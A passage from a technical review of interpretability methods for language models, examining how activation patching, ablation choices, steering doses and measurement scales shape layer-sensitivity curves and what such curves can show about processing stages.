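Hase and colleagues counted 74 of their 652 facts as having concentrated effects, which they defined as no more than three other layers reaching half of the highest value. This count is a poor guide to how many facts in GPT-J depend on one layer, because they used five-layer windows. A fact that depended on a single MLP would have five equally high values and would not be counted, unless that MLP was near one end of the model.

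### Probabilities and logits

The choice of measure can exaggerate a windowed peak further. Meng and colleagues scored outputs by probability, which changes slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in between. Suppose the right answer has one competing answer and trails it by 4 logits in the noisy run, so its probability is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. Suppose also that five neighbouring layers each restore 1.6 logits, and that their effects on the logits add.

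| Influential layers in the window | Gain in logits | Gain in probability | Sum of single-layer gains in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.292 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.672 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 0.899 | 0.261 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.964 | 0.326 |

A single-layer curve would show five barely visible bumps of 0.065 each, while a five-layer window would show a peak of 0.96, about three times their sum, even though the layers do not interact and none matters more than the others. On a logit scale, the single-layer curve would show an obvious plateau at 1.6, and the windowed peak of 8.0 would equal the sum of the five single-layer effects.

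Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda made this comparison on a real model in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, either in windows or one layer at a time, and added up the single-layer effects over the same windows. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original tracing, the peak from restoring whole windows was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, at layer 15, and its peak was also weak or missing with other measures and corruption methods.

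Across all the combinations Zhang and Nanda tested, including those with logit differences, the windowed peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed one, so the curved relation between logits and probability can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that a window may block corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it, or that the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone. Only the second explanation would be evidence for a stage, and the size of the peak doesn't distinguish between the two.

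Measuring probability instead of logit difference also changed where in the prompt the effect appeared. With five-layer windows and a swapped subject, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise instead of a swapped subject, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so changing the measure reversed which tokens mattered more. Part of the original finding about the last subject token may therefore be due to the measure.

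Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small contains two attention heads that lower the score of the right name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In Zhang and Nanda's swapped prompts, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could reduce it by 0.03 at most. Probability therefore missed one of the two heads, whereas logit difference detected both. A layer that lowers the right answer's score could likewise look inactive on a probability curve.

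### Noise and swapped tokens

Zhang and Nanda also replaced the noise with a different subject of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", in 145 matched pairs of prompts. The peak near layer 16 was clear with noise but hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapped subjects did, across window sizes and measures.

Noise does not always exaggerate peaks, however. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. So scaling every noise curve down would not correct for the choice of corruption.

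Meng and colleagues had tested several kinds of noise themselves. Their results changed little when they also corrupted the token after the subject, or when they drew noise that matched the spread of real token vectors in every direction. Noise with a third of the usual spread did so little damage that a restored layer had nothing to repair. These checks suggest that the peak is robust to the form of noise, but in all of them the noise gives the model vectors unlike those of any real subject.

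Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disturbs more than the fact it is meant to remove. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name into the answer normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. When the names were swapped, these heads attended just as strongly to the other name, but with noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had evidently damaged other parts of the computation. That damage should make restoration less effective, however, so it doesn't explain why the peak is taller for facts.

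Zhang and Nanda advised swapping tokens wherever possible, measuring logit difference, and trying single layers before windows. Their 2023 tests covered models of at most 6 billion parameters. Work from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on what to replace an ablated component with, a question Zhang and Nanda mostly left aside.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides an attention head's output into its average over some reference inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation, which inserts the head's output from another input, keeps the average but replaces the deviation with the one from that other input.

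These differences can reverse the order of two layers. Suppose layer A adds 2.5 to the score on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, while layer B adds 1.5 on half and subtracts 1.5 on the other half. The table gives the average squared change in the score from ablating each layer.

| | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A (2.5 or 1.5) | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer B (1.5 or −1.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

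Layer A matters more than layer B under zero ablation but less under the other two interventions. Layer A does nearly the same thing on every prompt. Layer B carries most of what distinguishes one prompt from another, as one would expect of a layer that retrieves a particular city.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) found such a reversal in GPT-2 small. They measured the effect of every attention and MLP sublayer at the last token of factual prompts, once by setting its output to zero and once by swapping in its output from another prompt. The first MLP ranked ninth of the 24 sublayers when outputs were zeroed, but first when they were swapped. When the model was completing "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the first MLP's output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

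On the paper's squared measure, swapping changed the score 2.31 times as much as zeroing did. In the table above, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only for a layer like B whose average is zero. Unless the excess is sampling error, simple addition cannot fully explain it. Holding late attention and MLP outputs at their normal values undid 82% of the swap's effect, so later layers probably react to the wrong content.

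The result also depended on which prompt supplied the replacement. When that prompt asked the same kind of question about a different subject, the first MLP's effect fell from 0.214 to 0.081. When it asked a different question about the same subject, the effect was still 0.172. The attention sublayer in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, with its effect falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same. Varying only the question would therefore show a strong early effect, while varying only the subject would make the late attention sublayer look relatively more important.

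Zero and mean ablation often give similar results, sometimes simply because average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that language models use for grammar. The performance drops from the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, average activations were within about 0.0001 of zero, so replacing a unit's activation with its average was almost the same as replacing it with zero. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero, so the choice of method mattered. Much of the classic work on layer-sensitivity curves, including causal tracing, used GPT-2 models.

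### What should survive a change of method

In two studies from 2026, the results held when the type of ablation changed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed sets of important attention heads and MLPs from five models on six tasks. The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the neurons most important for one domain in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct harms performance in that domain more than in others. This held for all four domains under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation (which inserts values from an altered prompt).

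*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a finding that failed the same check. Under resample ablation, circuits worked slightly better on the group of inputs they were extracted from, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation it was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished or reversed. The mean-ablation result is stronger evidence than the zero-ablation result, because mean ablation left more accuracy intact, while zero ablation nearly destroyed the larger models' performance and left little room for any difference to appear.

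The method of scoring components can matter more than the type of ablation. Li and Subramani selected important components with two automated methods that estimate the effect of patching without running every patch. For the same task, the two methods' selections shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, while one method's selections for two different tasks shared 56%. One of the methods also drew more of its components from early layers, so a histogram of important components by depth would change with the method. Using broader measures of importance, Abbes and colleagues found that the transformer layers that changed most during fine-tuning were near the output, whereas skipping layers near the input did the most harm.

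*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared four replacements for attention heads in GPT-2 small: zeros, averages, resampled values and random values with a matching spread. A ranking that accounts for heads backing each other up scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four. The standard ranking, based on ablating one head at a time, scored lower and varied more with the replacement, from 0.603 to 0.753.

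These checks involve neurons, heads and circuits, so they support layer curves only indirectly, but they suggest which features of a curve should be stable. A peak should stay within a few layers of its original position, and the strongest layers should keep roughly the same order, when the experimenter changes details that don't alter the question, such as the exact form of the noise, the reference inputs for a mean, or the use of logit difference instead of probability. The peak's absolute height may change, because probabilities and logits have different units and zeroing activations usually does more damage than replacing them with their mean. Its width should be taken from single-layer measurements, because a window of layers adds width of its own. If single layers show no effect even in logits, a windowed peak can support only a claim about the window as a whole.

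Other changes alter what the experiment tests, so the curve should change predictably. A layer that recalls the city should matter more when the experimenter swaps the landmark than when the experimenter swaps something else. If that layer's own output has a large effect, the residual-stream curve should rise there. A peak that stayed exactly the same under every intervention would be suspicious, since it might only mark a layer the model needs for any task. Zhang and Nanda found large effects in the first few layers for this reason and set those layers aside.

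By these standards, the original tracing result supports a broad claim better than a narrow one. The hump in the residual stream did not depend on using a window of layers, and Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although they always corrupted the subject with noise. This is reasonable evidence that the subject's vector has gathered useful information by the middle layers. The experiment that held MLPs fixed gives some support to the narrower claim that a particular band of MLPs supplies that information. The MLP peak gives much less support, because it shrinks when single layers replace windows and again when a real subject replaces the noise.

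## Slopes and humps that appear without any stage

A layer-sensitivity curve can slope or bulge even when no block of layers does anything special. Early layers have more layers after them, and late layers receive a residual stream that many others have already written to. Both differences change the effect of an intervention gradually with depth, so a slope or hump is evidence for a stage only if it goes beyond what these differences would produce.

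### Why skipping an early layer tends to do more harm

Abbes and colleagues give an approximate formula for the harm done by skipping a layer. For a network with N layers numbered from 0, and averaging over inputs, it comes to

rise in loss from skipping layer l ≈ −g · (I + J(N−1)) … (I + J(l+2)) (I + J(l+1)) u(l)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The vector u(l) is what layer l normally adds to the residual stream. Each bracket stands for one later layer, k. The identity matrix I passes a change along unaltered, as the stream does, and J(k), the Jacobian of layer k, gives the resulting change in what layer k adds to the stream. At the left, g, the gradient of the loss, measures how the loss responds to small changes in the final stream. The minus sign, which Abbes and colleagues leave out, is there because skipping layer l removes u(l).

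Multiplying out the brackets shows the routes by which a layer's contribution reaches the output. For layer 3 of a six-layer network, the product is

(I + J(5)) (I + J(4)) = I + J(4) + J(5) + J(5)J(4)

In a six-layer residual network with layers numbered from 0, layer 3's contribution can reach the output by four routes: directly, through layer 4, through layer 5, or through layer 4 and then layer 5. Layer 5 has only the direct route, while layer 0 has 32.

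More routes do not guarantee a larger effect. Suppose each of the six layers writes a contribution worth 1.0 point by the direct route, and every layer responds to a change in its input by adding a fixed fraction of that change.

| Response of each later layer | Effect of skipping layers 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Adds 20% of the change | 2.5, 2.1, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 |
| No response | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
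| Cancels 20% of the change | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |

The layers are identical in every row, but the curve can fall, stay flat or rise. Abbes and colleagues accept that early layers need not dominate, because later layers can amplify, suppress, rotate or cancel a change. They still expect a bias towards the input, because early contributions pass through more layers and help build the representations that all later layers work on.

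They also prove a lower limit on the first half's share of the total harm, but it is too weak to explain the slopes they measured. The proof assumes that layer 0 writes at least κ times as much as any other layer, and that no layer's output changes by more than β times a small change in its input. With κ = 10, β = 0.1 and 32 layers, the guaranteed share is 10 / (10 + 32 × 1.1³²), or about 1.5%, so the slope towards the input is mainly an experimental finding with a plausible explanation.

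### Opposite slopes in the same model

Abbes and colleagues call the rise in loss from skipping a layer the layer's Necessity. They compared it with Plasticity, how much the layer's weights change when the model learns a new task. They measured Plasticity with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For each model, they ranked the layers by each measure and averaged the correlation between the two rankings over ten tasks.

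The correlation was negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, where Necessity was concentrated near the input and Plasticity near the output. It was close to zero in the two largest transformers and positive in all four Mamba models, which use a running state instead of attention to carry information along the text. The table shows some of these results.

| Model | Correlation | Without layer 0 | Layer 0's share of Necessity |
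|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | −0.16 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | +0.10 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | +0.05 | 61% |
| Mamba-2.8B | +0.28 | +0.29 | 7% |

The two measures have opposed profiles even without layer 0, which accounts for most of the Necessity in a typical transformer and so might have produced the whole contrast. Leaving it out moved the average correlation for the eight smaller transformers only from −0.39 to −0.35. The opposition is weaker in some cases. The correlation for Qwen3-14B is −0.06, as close to zero as that for Qwen3-32B, and when Abbes and colleagues compared the two measures within one type of sublayer in Qwen3-8B, they found −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for MLPs.

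The spike at layer 0 is also too large to be explained by the number of layers after it. If every layer wrote equally useful contributions and amplified changes by the same factor, that factor would have to be 2.5 for layer 0 to account for 60% of the total. A change would then grow about 80 trillion times over the 35 later layers of Qwen3-8B. That much growth is implausible, so layer 0 must write something unusual. The other layers with the highest Necessity are scattered. In Qwen3-14B, they are typically layers 6, 8, 17, 29 and 30 of 40. A real ablation curve is therefore a spike followed by an uneven slope, unlike the smooth decline in the toy example. The tendency for layers nearer the input to matter more does fit other measurements, such as the shrinking contributions of later layers in Llama models and how easily researchers can delete middle layers.

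Abbes and colleagues explain the contrast with Mamba by saying that a Mamba model receives information about the current token at every layer, whereas a transformer receives it once, at the start. This is not fully convincing, because any layer of a transformer can read the original token vector from the residual stream. Training a transformer that receives the token vectors again at every layer, as they propose, would be a good test. If its profiles are still opposed to Mamba's, their explanation is wrong.

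Whatever the cause, neither slope marks where a particular operation begins or ends.

### A hump from two smooth trends

Two opposing trends affect how well steering works at each layer. The added vector has to point in a direction that already carries the intended meaning at that layer, which favours later layers. If the behaviour depends on further computation, enough layers must also remain to act on the vector, which favours earlier ones.

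Let x be relative depth, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, so the remaining depth is 1 − x. Suppose that the readability of a concept, meaning how fully the network has formed a representation of it, grows in proportion to x. If the effect of steering is the product of readability and remaining depth, it is proportional to x − x². The slope of this curve is 1 − 2x, which is zero at x = 1/2, so the effect peaks halfway through the network. If readability starts slowly and grows as x², the effect is proportional to x² − x³, whose slope is 2x − 3x², and the peak moves to x = 2/3.

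| Relative depth | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(1 − x) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |
| x²(1 − x) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 |

Both curves are smooth humps that peak at or just after the middle, although no layer does anything distinctive. Both humps are wide, with the first staying above half its maximum for 71% of the network's depth and the second for 58%. A hump's position is a poor test of whether gradual trends explain it, because a curve of the form x^a(1 − x)^b peaks at a/(a + b), which can be anywhere in the network. A hump much narrower than these would be harder to explain by gradual trends.

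The second factor does not apply to all steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final residual stream after steering at layer l as

h(l) + αv + R(α)

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and R(α) is everything that later layers add to the residual stream once the vector is in it. The vector can change the output directly, through αv, or through later layers, by changing R(α). Because each layer normalises its input, R(α) stays within fixed limits however large α becomes, while αv keeps growing. Very strong steering therefore works mostly through αv, and the shape of a steering curve can change with α.

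### Emotion steering in three models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing and steering curves in three models that accept text, audio and images. They steered the models' text towards joy, anger or sadness with a vector computed separately at each layer, and measured the change in the probability that a separate classifier gave to the intended emotion. They scaled each added vector to 12% of the residual stream's norm at that layer.

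They also tried to predict the best steering layer with a formula much like the product above. It multiplies probe accuracy above one threshold by the number of remaining layers above another.

| Model | Best probing layer (relative depth) | Best steering layer (relative depth) | Layer predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 16 |
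| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 10 |

The best steering layers are roughly where a product of two smooth trends would put them, and the best probing layers are spread over most of the network. Wang and colleagues call the steering band an "architectural invariant", which is too strong a claim for three models. Three peaks placed at random would fall within a band that narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM is also doubtful support, because steering it towards joy at four layers at once changed the score by only 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to +0.122. Since the model barely responds, the peak of its curve may be noise.

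The formula's two successes are also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues chose both thresholds separately for each model, so they had two adjustable numbers to match one peak. For Phi-4, the chosen thresholds imply that steering has no effect from layer 17 onwards, which puts the predicted peak right at the cutoff. The failure on MiniCPM is more informative because the formula missed by nine layers even with two adjustable thresholds. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor, specific to each architecture, sets a minimum depth for steering. Or they may have measured the wrong kind of readability. In Qwen, they chose the best probing layer by training probes on audio and images and testing them on text. How well the probes do on text may depend little on whether later layers can use an emotion vector when writing.

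In the main result, steering at the right layers works 26 times better than steering at the layer where probes do best, but it injects at four layers instead of one.

| Layers steered in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

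Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by about 7, and injecting at four layers instead of one multiplies it by another 3.6. Four times the effect at layer 18 would be 0.608, so the larger total dose is enough to explain the second increase. The sevenfold increase is also uncertain, because the interval for layer 18 just includes zero and the two single-layer intervals overlap. A separate sweep over all 28 layers, with more generations, found a similar best value of +0.194 at layer 18. Layer 27 is also an extreme comparison because it is the model's last layer, so the vector has no later layers to act through.

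Wang and colleagues interpret the curves as stages. In Qwen, steering worked best at layer 19, probe accuracy reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, and the logit lens first ranked the emotion word among the top 50 tokens at layer 23. They conclude that steering works best in a window after the representation is stable but before the model selects a word. They may be right, but the steering hump would look much the same without such a window. Its peak also moved between layers 18 and 20 depending on the dose and on how they averaged the results, so an ordering that relies on a one-layer gap is fragile.

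The hump's width could in principle distinguish the two accounts. If readability is x², the effect at layer 25 of Qwen should still be 43% of its maximum, or about 0.08, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as near zero. But their interval at layer 27 extends about 0.1 either way, and measurements of that precision can barely distinguish 0.08 from a value near zero.

### Steering that works best near the output

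Billa's experiments showed that a highly accurate probe can be useless for choosing a steering layer. A better predictor of the best layer was logit-lens accuracy, which measures how often the right answer is already the top prediction at each layer. For five kinds of question in Gemma-2-2B, this accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The best steering layers were 22 to 24 of 26, well after the band that Wang and colleagues found.

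The direct route explains why the peak can be so late. The answers were single tokens such as "Thursday" or "France", and steering towards one needs little further computation if the vector already points towards that token in the unembedding. Steering towards joy changes the tone of a whole passage, which probably depends more on later layers. The two findings are compatible if the number of remaining layers matters for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, but then no single band of layers is best for steering in general.

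Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 for the five kinds of question. Any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate, so Billa also controlled for layer number. This reduced the pooled correlation to 0.51, and the correlation for geography questions was no longer statistically significant. But the control removes only a straight-line trend, and both curves are flat for most of the network before rising steeply.

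Within this model, the predictor adds little over a fixed rule of always steering at layer 24. The table gives the rise in the target token's probability from steering at the best layer, at the layer chosen by the logit lens, and at layer 24.

| Kind of question | Best layer | Logit-lens choice | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
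| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

The fixed rule ignores the concept and still achieves between 79% and 100% of the best possible effect, so the logit lens mostly shows here that these answers become steerable late. Billa's choices also exclude the final layer. When it was included, the logit lens picked layer 25 for geography, where steering had almost no effect. The logit lens is more useful for predicting which concepts one can steer at all. In five models, a concept's best logit-lens accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, over 23 or 24 controlled pairs of answers.

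### Fixed doses in a growing stream

Many steering experiments add a vector of the same length at every layer, but the residual stream usually grows with depth because layers keep adding to it. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the stream's norm rose exponentially in all the models tested. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) describes a less regular pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rapid growth in the early layers, a stable middle and a sharp rise near the output. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the norm in Gemma-2-2B more than doubles in two layers, from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24.

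Layers normalise their input, so how much an added vector changes that input depends on the vector's size relative to the stream. A vector of length 10, added at right angles, would turn the stream in Gemma by 7.6 degrees at layer 22 and by 3.0 degrees at layer 24. The angle seems to matter most for the intended effect. When *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) held the angle of steered activations fixed and varied only their norm, task performance hardly changed, although the fluency of the text did.

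Growth in the stream's norm can create a hump even when enough layers remain after the intervention. Suppose that readability equals relative depth x, which runs from 0 to 1, and that the norm grows as e^(2x), making it 7.4 times as large at the end as at the beginning. The relative size of a fixed dose then falls as e^(−2x), and x · e^(−2x) peaks at x = 1/2. If the effect is also proportional to the remaining depth, 1 − x, norm growth moves the peak from 0.50 to 0.29. A fixed dose can also be too strong at early layers. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large coefficients reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy when applied early, and that later layers were generally better places to intervene.

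Even a clear failure is hard to interpret when steering strength isn't reported relative to the norm of the residual stream. Khan and colleagues found that steered text became incoherent at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. They blamed the higher norm there, which they thought made the same coefficients about 2.5 times more forceful. But their formula adds a coefficient times a fixed vector, so the same coefficient is about 2.5 times weaker relative to the stream. Their explanation would require coefficients multiplied by the norm, and even then the relative strength would be the same at both layers.

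The usual remedy is to set the dose as a fraction of the stream's norm. Wang and colleagues did this, so norm growth cannot explain their hump in the way just described. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the norm at each token position, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a typical norm for the whole layer.

The fraction still has to be sensible. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a model's assessment of hazards in images, rejects a dose equal to the full norm because that would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. This objection applies to a dose of 100% more than to relative doses in general, since about 14% of the norm would have matched the natural contrast. Billa used the raw difference between average activations, so the dose at each layer was the length of that difference. If the difference grew with depth,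 larger doses may account for part of the late peak.

Norm scaling also biases the curve towards late layers whenever the direct route dominates. In Gemma, a 12% dose has length 9 at layer 22 but length 23 at layer 24. Both vectors stay in the stream until the unembedding, so the later injection has about 2.5 times the direct effect. A hump that stays at the same layers under both fixed and relative doses is more convincing evidence of a stage than one that appears under only one of them.

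### What to compare a curve with

Injecting random vectors of the same length at every layer shows how much of a curve comes from the layers' general sensitivity to disturbance. Billa measured this sensitivity for arithmetic questions in Gemma-2-2B as the logits' response to small random vectors, per unit of added length. The response fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at the last layer. Steering was most effective where random vectors did relatively little, so general sensitivity does not explain Billa's late peak. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, subtracting the random result raises the effect at layer 18 from 0.152 to 0.219 and lowers the effect at layer 27 to 0.002. The difference between these two effects is a better measure than their ratio, which could take almost any value because its denominator is so small.

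Vectors for other concepts are a stricter control than random vectors, which rarely resemble anything the network represents. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) measures whether steering towards Paris favours words about Paris over words about Tokyo, which separates a specific effect from a general push towards cities. When Wang and colleagues injected each of five emotion vectors and scored all five emotions, only joy was clearly specific in both Qwen and Phi-4. A steering hump for anger or sadness may therefore reflect a broader change in tone.

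Ablating layers in an untrained network with the same architecture shows which slopes exist before the model has learned anything. Abbes and colleagues cite a warning from image classifiers, where Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that some maps of the important parts of an input survived, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. An experimenter can run the same check on a layer curve, but should measure the change in the logits, relative to their normal size, instead of the loss. A network that guesses almost evenly among 256,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.5 whether or not it has all its layers, so a slope visible in the logits would not appear in the loss.

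Some slopes come from training but appear for every task. An untrained network can't account for these, so the trained model's curves for unrelated tasks are also needed as a baseline. Abbes and colleagues compared Necessity profiles across ten tasks, ranging from writing code to answering questions about a passage, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape. In nine of the ten transformers, every pair of tasks scored at least 0.92. Much of this agreement comes from the spike at layer 0, because cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest values. With that layer excluded, a hump that appears for questions about landmarks but not for code would be much better evidence of a stage than one that appears for both.

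## Sharp peaks and abrupt steps

A single event can produce both a sharp peak and an abrupt step, although people usually read the peak as the place where the model carries out an operation and the step as the place where a stage ends. In a transformer, the event is often just attention copying information from one token position to another.

### One transfer, three curves

Suppose a model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and is given two prompts, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Louvre is in the city of". For simplicity, each landmark is one token. Attention copies the information that the answer depends on from the landmark's position to the last token in only three layers: a quarter in layer 18, half in layer 19 and a quarter in layer 20. An experimenter patches activations from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run and measures the shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The largest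 possible shift is 8.0 points, and the effects are additive.

| What the experimenter patches | Layers 0–17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer, landmark token | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Residual stream entering the layer, last token | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Attention output of the layer, last token | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The first row steps down, the second steps up and the third has a peak. The third row's value at each layer equals how much the first row falls, and the second rises, between that layer and the next. A reader might conclude from the first row alone that a long stage ends at layer 20, or from the third alone that layer 19 recalls the city.

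Neither conclusion follows, because the table does not show where the model works out the city. In one version of the network, the MLP in layer 5 writes the city at the landmark's position. In another, the MLPs in layers 2 to 17 each write a sixteenth of it there. In a third, attention copies only the identity of the landmark, and the MLPs in layers 21 to 28 look up the city at the last token. All three versions produce the same table, provided the lookup responds in proportion to what attention has copied. Patching the landmark's position before the lookup replaces the landmark itself, and the remaining layers then look up the Louvre's city instead of the Colosseum's. Patching after the lookup replaces the city as well. The effect is 8.0 points either way, so the lookup does not change the curve, and the step shows only when information moves from the landmark's position to the last token.

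Patching MLP outputs one layer at a time would distinguish the three versions. The first would show a spike of 8.0 at layer 5, the second a plateau of 0.5 at the landmark token, and the third a plateau of 1.0 at the last token.

### Transfers in trained models

Khan, P and Shaik (*Deneb-Vritra*, 2026) measured all three shapes in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options in a single pass. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, and the model gives each option a score at its marker. They moved every name to a different option's description, then copied parts of the residual stream from the original input into the altered one. The table shows how much of the lead that the correct option lost in the swap was restored by the copying, in a fine-tuned version of Laya and for two of the four kinds of question.

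| Patched after layer | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Marker tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

For the third shape, Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own name. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 cut the share of questions on which the model followed a misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. When the names were in their proper places, accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

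Real transfers are less tidy than the toy one. In the toy model, the two stream curves always add up to the full effect, but here they add up to 1.46 after layer 16. Evidently, clean markers resist most of the influence of misplaced names, while clean names can still partly repair corrupted markers. Some information about the names also reaches the markers much earlier, since a probe could identify an option's name from its marker at layer 0 with at least 90% accuracy. The step therefore shows when the transfer that the decision depends on happens, which may not be when the information first arrives.

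In studies of factual recall, the model seems to build up much of its information about a subject well before attention transfers it to the last token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention from the last token to the subject, using windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They also applied the logit lens at the last subject token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens at each layer appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share rose throughout the layers to nearly half. Sensitivity to blocked attention thus peaked after a long, gradual build-up that had no peak of its own. Geva and colleagues say their method finds where information propagates, whereas causal tracing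 finds where it is located.

A model can recall a fact about ten layers before it moves that fact to the end of the prompt. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They found that the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do most of the lookup at the last token of the athlete's name. By layer 6, a linear classifier built from the model's own weights could read the sport at that token with about 90% accuracy. The attention heads that carry the sport to the end of the prompt are in layer 16 and later, so a patching curve at the athlete's name should stay high until at least layer 16.

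In other cases, the computation happens right beside the step. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Patching the token for the day stopped changing the answer after layers 15 to 17, and the answer appeared at the last token around layer 18. That pattern would also arise if the model worked out "Wednesday" at the token for Monday and then copied it to the last token. To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied the last token's layer-15 activations from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of cases the model answered "Saturday", two days after Thursday. At layer 15 the last token therefore held the number but not yet the day or the answer, so the addition had to come later. They also identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP that perform the addition.

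The step in Llama's curve is within a layer or two of the computation it is used to locate, while the step expected in Pythia's curve would be off by about ten layers. The curves look alike, so it takes another experiment to tell whether a given step is close to the computation.

### The layer where instruction-following begins

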